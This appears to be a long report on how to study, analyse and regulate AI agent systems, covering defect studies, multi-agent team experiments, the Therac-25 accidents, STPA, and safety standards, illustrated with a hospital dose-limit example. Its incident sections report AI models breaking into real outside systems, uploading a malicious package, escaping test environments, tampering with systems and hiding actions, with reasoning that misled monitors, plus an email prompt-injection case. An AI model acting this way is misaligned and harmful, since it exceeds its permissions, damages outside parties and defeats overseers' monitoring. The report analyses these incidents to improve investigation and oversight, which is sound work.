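Another approach is to study so many projects that their peculiarities average out. In 2014 Ray, Posnett, Filkov and Devanbu published a study of 729 GitHub projects in 17 programming languages. They counted the commits that fixed bugs and adjusted for each project's age, size and number of developers. They found that 11 of the languages were associated with either more or fewer bug fixes than average.

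*On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed an earlier study's data on programming languages and defects. Repeating the original analysis showed a statistical association with defects for ten languages. Seven remained after the data was cleaned, since some files counted as TypeScript, for instance, were translation files that also ended in ".ts". Correcting the statistics as well left four, with effects the paper calls "exceedingly small". Two of the original study's four questions could not be retested because code was missing and the data did not match.

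In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (Ray, Devanbu and Filkov, 2019), three of the original authors objected to the claim that their study was beyond repair. They pointed out that they had reported only a weak association and had warned in the abstract that it might have other causes, such as certain kinds of people preferring certain kinds of language. That is a fair defence of their tone, but a warning about causes does not address the reanalysis's doubts about whether most of the associations existed.

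Researchers who look for the effects of agents in public code will face the same problem. They have to identify which changes an agent wrote and which changes fixed a fault, and a larger sample won't correct errors in those labels.

### When teams of agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of agent designs. It avoids the labelling problem because the researchers built every system themselves. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team. In the independent team, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The centralized team had a coordinator, the decentralized team debated as equals, and the hybrid team combined a coordinator with some direct conversation between agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, using up to nine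 models from three companies and six benchmarks. Every design had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget.

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously between tasks. The last two columns of the table give the change in success relative to the single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
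| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The traces help explain the extremes. For the financial questions, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and used its budget on messages.

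Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The table roughly fits this. Above 45%, the best team did slightly better than a single agent on one task and worse on two. Below 45%, only financial analysis improved much, so a low single-agent success rate seems to leave room for a team to help without making it likely that it will.

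Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, rather than the increase in failed tasks. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

They also fitted a statistical model to predict which design would do best. For combinations it had not seen, it picked the right design 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 54% for a model based only on the agents' general ability. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark and predicted its success rates from the other five, the model predicted poorly. On unseen combinations, it explained about 37% of the variation in success, while a much simpler version using only the agents' ability and the numbers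 of tools and agents explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little to the prediction.

Updating the hospital's dose limits is a seventh task. It divides naturally by drug, like the financial questions, but a single agent probably succeeds on well over 45% of tables already. The finding still isn't a reason to remove the reviewer, because Kim and colleagues split a fixed budget among the agents, so every message left less for the work itself, whereas the hospital can give its reviewer a separate budget. In the study, errors from rounding and unit conversion appeared in 21% to 24% of the single agents' work, and a coordinator only reduced this to 18%, which is one more reason to leave the conversions to a conventional program.

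### How large a team

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks drew on his experience with OS/360 to warn that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies the idea to agents that build web applications. As the team grew, the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) used by each agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. The team's total token use kept increasing.

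Eight agents may not be the best team size. If T(n) is the total tokens used by n agents, the average T(n)/n is lowest where one more agent would add about as many tokens as the average agent already uses. Coordination starts to raise the average at that point, but this doesn't show whether the application works. A hospital would care about the total bill and the number of wrong limits.

The best team size also varies with the model. When Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven, while the decentralized team built on a stronger model did best with fewer. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment is closer to what a hospital needs, because it compared ways of assigning responsibility by their effect on simulated intensive-care patients.

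### What field studies measure

Laboratory comparisons leave out workplace conditions such as deadlines and review by colleagues. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

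The tools are much better now, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between developers' estimates and their measured times is still a good reason to distrust surveys. METR's follow-up, described in February 2026, had a new difficulty because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Developers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, but the range of uncertainty included no change, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

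Few trials follow code after it is written. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, a review by Alenezi (2026), describes one that did, a trial by Borg and colleagues involving 151 professional developers. Those with AI assistance finished their task in about 31% less time. Different developers then extended the resulting programs without AI, and whether the original author had used AI made no significant difference to their speed or the quality of their work. This design addresses part of the problem Kitchenham and colleagues described, because it follows a technique's effects into the next stage of a project.

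Larger studies use records that companies already keep. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

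Both studies provide evidence about productivity, but they also show that the measured effect depends heavily on the stage of the process being measured. The same tools can nearly triple activity at one end of the process and have a far smaller effect at the other. An order to double output makes productivity even harder to measure, because a developer can comply by splitting one change into two.

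The reversal rate is a poor measure of safety. If a firm reverses 2% of its changes and goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000, it reverses 40 instead of 20, and users meet twice as many faults although the rate hasn't changed. People also reverse only the mistakes they notice. At the hospital, a wrong limit would count as a success in every monthly report until someone mistyped a dose and exposed the error. If reviewers have half as long for each change, they may miss more mistakes, and a lower reversal rate could then mean that the checking has got worse. The rate also counts every reversal equally, whether the change misspelled a menu or removed an alarm.

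A safety study would have to look for mistakes by planting errors or rechecking random samples, instead of waiting for complaints. It would also have to count serious errors separately from trivial ones.

### Models that change faster than studies

By the time researchers have designed, run and published a trial, developers may have stopped using the models they tested. At the pace METR estimates, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, before Kim and colleagues could run it on their last two benchmarks, so those have results for eight models instead of nine. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best ones.

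This is a serious objection to any study whose main result is a number, such as how often a particular model misreads a unit. It matters less when researchers study a relation that holds for a reason that doesn't depend on the model's ability. For example, if each step of a task needs the result of the step before, agents can't do the steps at the same time, however good they are. If nobody compares the agents' answers, no agent can correct another's mistake. Relations like these are good candidates for codified knowledge.

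The 45% threshold is a less certain candidate, because Kim and colleagues found it in the data and nothing in their explanation requires that figure. When they tested their statistical model on newer AI models, its predictions were off by about 8 percentage points on average, which is encouraging, but the test used only one benchmark, web research. The general idea behind the threshold may well outlast the figure. It also gives a reason to keep checking, because as models improve, single agents will do well on more tasks, and a reviewer that once caught many errors may come to raise mostly false alarms.

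Researchers can therefore publish a relation together with the test that supports it, so that other people can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. For agents this is cheap. The hospital could keep 200 old documents with known answers and, at each release, run all of them through two designs, say a single agent and the team with a reviewer. Documents that both designs get right, or both get wrong, don't help to choose between them. Suppose that leaves 14, and the single agent fails on 12 of these while the team fails on 2. If the designs were equally good, each of the 14 would be like the toss of a coin, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

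2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.3%

The hospital would have good reason to keep its team for this model. If the advantage shrank to 8 against 6 with the next model, the hospital would learn that the reviewer's benefit may not last when the model changes.

One hospital's retests are evidence about only one system. If twenty hospitals ran the same comparison on their own documents, and registered it beforehand so that disappointing results would still be reported, they would learn whether a reviewer agent generally helps with this kind of work. Someone would still have to read the traces to find out why the team failed on those two documents.

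## Failure analysis: explaining what went wrong

Engineers distinguish five stages between a mistake and an injury. A fault is a defect, such as code in a unit converter that mishandles micrograms. An error is a wrong state that the fault produces while the system runs, such as a dose limit in the draft table that is far too high. A failure occurs when the system does not do what people require of it, for example by releasing the wrong table. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions, and it begins when the hospital's pumps load that table. The accident happens when a nurse mistypes a dose, no alarm sounds and the overdose injures a patient.

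Any stage can occur without the next, since a reviewer may correct the error and a nurse may never mistype the dose. Investigators work backwards from the harm, but with agents they often can't trace it to the fault, because nobody can identify the part of a model that misread a number.

People who report on AI use some of these words differently. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts these definitions, under which a wrong limit that has hurt nobody is a hazard. AI companies often call hazards incidents too.

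### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so little is known about how AECL developed the software.

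The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, and a filter spread the X-rays evenly and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it could burn through the patient.

The Therac-20, an older model, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous combinations of settings. AECL decided to leave some of these out of the Therac-25 and rely on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing parts of the older machines' code.

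In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. It still gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either number. Supporting the first figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. AECL's engineers told the physicist that the machine could not have done it.

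After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they redesigned the switch system and claimed that this improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, the staff discounted an overdose partly because of this claim. The unfounded figure gave a false impression of the risk and discouraged people from investigating an actual injury.

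In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software did not register changes made during most of that time. It moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed, because the overdose had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to continue, and the patient died five months later.

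AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing, and the clinic put it back into service. Four days later the same thing happened to another patient, who died within three weeks. This time the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54, and they discovered that it depended on how fast the operator typed. AECL then told its customers to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch beneath it.

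The next overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. Each pass through the program added one to the counter, but it could hold nothing above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed a button while the counter was at zero. The patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April from complications of the overdose.

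AECL could fix either bug with a small change to the program, but that fix would not have protected patients from the other bug. Leveson and Turner warn that "There is always another software bug." The Therac-20 is the best evidence for their view. It had the same editing bug that killed the patients in Tyler, but its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. A physicist in Chicago traced the bug after noticing that the machine's fuses blew whenever new students used it.

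AECL eventually added hardware that checked the turntable and an independent circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not be certain that every dangerous software problem was gone, but was confident that the new protections would prevent a catastrophe.

### Chains, complexity and control

The oldest way to explain an accident is as a chain of events. The Tyler operator mistyped a letter and corrected it quickly, the software missed the correction, and the strong beam came on without its target. If any one of these events had not happened, the patient would have been safe. A chain helps establish what happened and in what order, but the investigator has to decide where it begins. Starting with the typing mistake leads to disabling a key, while starting with AECL's design decisions leads to adding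 interlocks. Aviation investigators have a classification that prompts them to look further back. Ezell and colleagues explain that it covers unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, supervision and the organisation as a whole.

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more pessimistic explanation in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and so tightly coupled that one problem causes the next before anyone can step in. He called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning inevitable rather than frequent. He also warned that adding safety devices can create new interactions.

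The Therac-25's editing bug fits Perrow's description, since it depended on an operator's typing speed. But the Therac-20 had the same bug, and its fairly simple interlocks prevented injuries. Perrow's account therefore explains why surprises recur better than why some of them kill people. It also suggests that the hospital could loosen the coupling. If a new table ran on a few closely watched pumps for a day before going to the rest, people would have time to notice a problem.

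Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, treats safety as a control problem. In her view, an accident happens when a system fails to enforce a constraint, such as "the strong beam must never come on without its target". Whoever or whatever enforces a constraint needs both a way to act on the process and accurate feedback about it. The Tyler operator could stop the treatment, but the screen showed an underdose. AECL could change the machine, but had no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents. A government study found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

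This approach can explain accidents in which every component works as its designers intended, which a search for a broken part would miss. However, after an accident an analyst can describe almost anything as a missing control, and the theory offers little help in deciding which of fifty mattered most. The main advantage of the approach for the hospital is that people can use it before anyone gets hurt.

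### Analysing the pumps before an accident

Leveson's method is called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, and it has four steps.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. At the hospital, the loss is an injury from a wrong dose, and one hazard is a pump whose stored information does not match the drug in the bag.

Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The committee instructs the coordinator agent, which instructs the workers. The pharmacist controls the harness by approving or rejecting a table, and the harness controls the pumps. The drawing already shows a gap in the hospital's design, which gives the pharmacist no information about which table each pump is actually using.

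The third step is to ask how each instruction could be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities, shown in the table for the case where the harness sends a new table to the pumps.

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The committee lowers a limit after an injury, but the harness never sends the new table. |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The harness sends a table with a wrong limit. |
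| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | New, stronger bags of morphine reach a ward before the new table does. |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The transfer ends after reaching 200 of 300 pumps. |

In the fourth step, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. Suppose the hospital switches to bags with twice as much morphine per millilitre, and the new table records the change. A pump with the old table still calculates the volume from the old strength, so it delivers twice the dose the nurse entered. This can happen even if the agents copy every figure correctly, the reviewer finds no mismatch and the pharmacist approves the right table, because the coordinator has no information about when the bags will arrive.

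None of the five release checks in the hospital's specification would prevent this overdose, because they only check the table's contents. The analysis adds a constraint that nobody may deliver the stronger bags to a ward until every pump there reports that it has the new table. To enforce this, the hospital has to add the missing feedback from the pumps. STPA doesn't estimate how likely the overdose is, and a team with nobody from the pharmacy might never have thought of the bags.

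So far, few published studies apply STPA or fault trees to AI agents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a related system, a tool in which language models help people carry out hazard analyses. The controllers include the model, a layer of automatic checks, a voting system and an engineer on call. The analysis identified hazards such as unlogged model calls, reports sent out while checks are still failing, and governing instructions that change between runs. The tool's developers carried out the analysis themselves, so an outsider might find hazards they overlooked. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) mentions an attempt to build fault trees by having language models suggest possible causes from incident reports, but it describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent".

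### Finding the step that failed

Researchers who study failed agent teams usually start with traces. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues had experts read traces and sort the failures into 14 kinds. They then used a language model to label a larger set. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports a total of 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

The 14 kinds of failure belong to three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists shares of failures that seem to come from the original data. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% of failures. Among individual kinds, agents disobeyed the task's specification in 11.8% of cases, approved wrong results in 9.1% and failed to ask about something unclear in 6.8%.

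Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Today's models are much stronger than the ones they studied, and the shares of each kind of failure have probably changed. Their argument about structure has held up better. In Srinivasan's sepsis experiment, the most capable model still did far worse as a team than alone.

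Knowing the kind of failure doesn't tell a developer where it began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the decisive error by imagining a correction. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. An action by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that action corrected) = 0

The researchers collected failures from 127 agent systems and had people mark the agent and step responsible for each one, choosing the earliest step if several qualified. They then asked language models to identify the same agent and step. They showed the models the whole log, showed them one step at a time, or had them repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

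Those figures describe older models. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews newer methods, including a small model trained on runs with known causes of failure. Its developers obtained these runs by replaying failed ones with corrections and by planting faults in successful ones. Planted faults may be easier to find than agents' own mistakes. According to the review, most methods rely on traces and don't use the pattern of which agents communicate with which.

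The definition does not always identify the best repair. Suppose the hospital's first worker drops a unit at step 12, the second guesses it wrongly at step 20 and the reviewer misses the mistake at step 31. Correcting any of these actions would have kept the error out of the table, but under the definition the first worker is at fault because it acted earliest. The best repair may be a required unit field in the handover, which would stop the same failure whichever agent caused it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes can interact, which is closer to how Leveson explains accidents.

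Replays also need to be repeated. If the agents would succeed 60% of the time when restarted from step 12 without any correction, one success after a correction is almost no evidence about the cause. The hospital would have to restart the run many times with the correction and many times without it, then compare the success rates.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

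On 30 July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they could reach was simulated, and the company accepted this as the explanation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now judged that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

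The experiments behind this change show how each kind of evidence can mislead an investigator. The trace contains the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result from the incident in isolation, judged that 79% came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described only 1% that way. An automatic monitor that read the reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nobody was at risk.

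Asking the model was no more reliable. Anthropic stopped the recorded run at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged that it might be in 13% of cases, and in 27% when Anthropic promised in the question that its operators would not read the answer. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission more than half the time.

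Anthropic also edited the recorded run and let the model continue from there. At one point in the run, stronger signs that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88% of replies, up from about 11%. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way, which suggests that its stated belief did not drive its actions. Only unambiguous evidence stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

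Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these replays. Another model had to invent some of the tool results, and a run restarted halfway already contains bad behaviour that the model may continue. But a single original run can mislead too. In one, an internal research model stopped after recognising that its target was real. This looked reassuring, but in most of the replays the model continued the attack.

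The problem may get worse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The hospital should therefore treat an agent's explanation as a lead to follow up. If the reviewer agent reports that it checked the unit in row 14, the harness's record of tool calls will show whether it opened the page, though not why it might have skipped it.

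Explaining the incidents as a chain of events would also overstate the role of the open connection. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

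### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI reported in August that agents had escaped restricted test environments, worked together and tampered with company systems, and that some had tried to hide what they were doing.

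Another case became public only because outsiders found it. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made to a German-language wiki since mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the event because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". It then promised a standard for deciding what to disclose, and published six cases in September and four in October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 published cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

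On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and reached both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI notified the agency responsible twelve weeks later, on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) adds that OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to individual patient records.

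The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. *Breached!* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also be affected. Emails and texts published in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays in Canberra. But for twelve weeks the agency did not know that anything had happened, so it could not look for damage, close the gap or save its own records. A hospital in that position would keep using a table that an intruder might have changed.

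### Comparison with aviation

Aviation investigators have also worked for decades on how to learn from rare failures, and four of their practices are useful for judging these disclosures.

The first is independent investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents separately from the regulator. Manufacturers contribute their expertise, but the board writes the findings. AI companies have moved partly in this direction. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that two independent firms published their own reports on the breach, and it lists what OpenAI had still not disclosed. OpenAI analysed the wiki and Medicare cases itself.

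Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. This is better than relying only on the company's own account. But in a different project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An air accident board doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to publish its findings, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of another METR review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions to it.

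Aviation also protects people who report problems. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. OpenAI has introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), but an internal process cannot protect employees from their own employer in the same way. The closest parallel may be METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes two cases that companies shared anonymously.

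Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, and investigators take charge of them afterwards, but AI companies hold the records of their own incidents. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that 15 US states demanded that evidence be preserved after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic did better by publishing the full Mythos 5 transcript, which lets other people test its conclusions.

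Records of what agents did are useful only if someone searches them, because a misbehaving agent may leave no visible damage. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. The company found it in August while collecting material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. OpenAI's late discoveries suggest that it was not searching its own records quickly enough either.

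Finally, the safety board publishes the status of each recommendation until the recommendation can be closed. Anthropic has announced better monitoring, more isolated test environments and stricter requirements for its partners. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is some evidence of improvement, but a 30% rate would be a poor reason to close a recommendation. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have the job of deciding when each repair is finished, and the same is true of OpenAI's cases.

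Collections of incidents could reveal patterns that no single investigation finds. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events from 2022 to 2026. Agents built on generative AI acted in 336 of them, of which 81 (24%) caused actual harm. The researchers warn that this share can't serve as an estimate of risk because it reflects which events people publish. Many of the rest are demonstrations by security researchers, and the millions of uneventful runs are not included.

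### What an agent incident record should contain

Ezell and colleagues argue that public incident databases mostly lack the information needed to find causes. In one of their examples, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. The public reports describe what could happen, but without the logs, outsiders can't tell whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. These two problems may need different repairs.

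One way to analyze an agent's failure is to sort the possible causes into three kinds, all of which can contribute to a single incident. System factors come from training and design, such as poor standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a smudged document or a broken tool. Cognitive errors, a term that doesn't imply a human mind, are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking a number.

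The first three rows of the table below follow their recommendations. The last two cover matters that proved important in the Therac-25 accidents.

| What to record | At the hospital | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: all prompts, outside information, reasoning, actions and results, with times | The scanned page, the workers' messages and the reviewer's verdict | Whether an agent misread the page or lost the unit in a handover |
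| System details: exact model version, settings, harness code and recent changes | The model update installed a week earlier | Whether a change introduced the problem |
| Tool details: version, permissions, errors, and state before and after use | The unit converter and each version of the draft | Whether a tool returned a wrong figure or gave an agent too much access |
| What people saw and did | The summary the pharmacist approved and the alarms nurses overrode | Why the human checks did not stop it |
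| Harm, repairs and later tests | The affected pumps, the new check and its test results | Whether the repair works and the case can be closed |

Much of this is sensitive. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the full logs for investigators who need them. The hospital could then share a useful account of a wrong limit without publishing any patient's details.

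The hospital must also decide how long to keep the logs. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 policy under which Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A wrong dose limit can go unnoticed for far longer, so the hospital has to keep its own logs for as long as any pump uses the table and for some time afterwards.

Even complete logs won't let anyone replay the incident if the supplier has withdrawn the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators of serious incidents secure access to the same version of the model under the same conditions. The hospital should agree on this access with its supplier before the agents prepare their first table.

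## Standards and professional responsibility

A hospital that learns from an accident protects other hospitals only if the lesson reaches them. Engineers usually pass these lessons on by writing them into standards, but people use the word "standard" to mean four different things.

An interface standard lets separately made parts work together, as a plug fits a socket. The hospital's agents could follow every interface standard and still produce a table with the wrong dose limits. A process standard covers how developers work, for example by requiring someone other than the author to review each change. A product requirement, such as the rule that an infusion pump must sound an alarm when its tube is blocked, applies to the finished product. A qualification, such as a pharmacist's licence, sets out what a person must know or be able to do before taking on certain work.

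### How exploding boilers led to a code

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, compared software with steam engines in a 1992 paper (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because a boiler might explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other makers sold high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and more economical. Steamboats were the first to use them widely. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

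Engineers understood the steam engine much better than its boiler. They added safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Nobody fully understood how pressure built up or what corrosion did to the metal, and owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Operators and owners took most of the blame, and designers took hardly any.

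The first attempts at regulation achieved little. In 1817 a British parliamentary committee recommended frequent inspections, but nobody acted on it. Thomas Hart Benton, a US senator who helped defeat one safety bill, said he had never had an accident on a steamboat and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying boiler explosions, with the US government's first research grant for technology. Its reports disproved popular theories about the causes, gave guidelines for building boilers, and urged Congress to regulate both boilers and engineers. The laws that followed in the United States and Britain compensated the families of dead passengers but set no inspection criteria or qualifications for engineers, and explosions did not become rarer. Congress passed an effective law in 1852, after several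 more disasters, and steamboat accidents fell. The law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, which kept exploding. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States. These figures aren't adjusted for the number of boilers in each country, but a difference in boiler numbers probably can't explain a gap of 27 to 1. American engineers adopted uniform boiler codes in the 1910s, about sixty years after the steamboat law.

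The useful rules came after the research, because until then nobody knew enough to specify a safe boiler. Agent developers seem to be where boiler makers were when they relied on the lead plug. They add reviewer agents without fully understanding why the worker agents make mistakes, and the reviewers sometimes fail for the same reasons. Front-page news of steamboat explosions also helped drive the boiler laws, whereas an agent's mistake, such as a wrong dose limit in a pump, can go unnoticed for years.

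### IEC 61508 and DO-178C

Developers of safety-critical software have had standards for decades. IEC 61508, whose first parts appeared in 1998, covers electronic safety systems in industry. It starts from how much a safety function has to reduce a risk. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high about once in ten years, and the owner can accept a burst only once in 50,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and a function at level n must have a probability p of failing when needed in the range

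10^−(n+1) ≤ p < 10^−n

One in 5,000 is 2 × 10⁻⁴, so this shut-off belongs at level 3. For functions that operate continuously, the range for level n is 10^−(n+5) to 10^−(n+4) dangerous failures per hour.

Engineers can often estimate how likely hardware is to fail from the failure records of its parts. For software, IEC 61508 instead has tables that rate techniques by safety integrity level. They recommend formal methods at levels 2 and 3, for instance, and highly recommend them at level 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the decision to an assessor.

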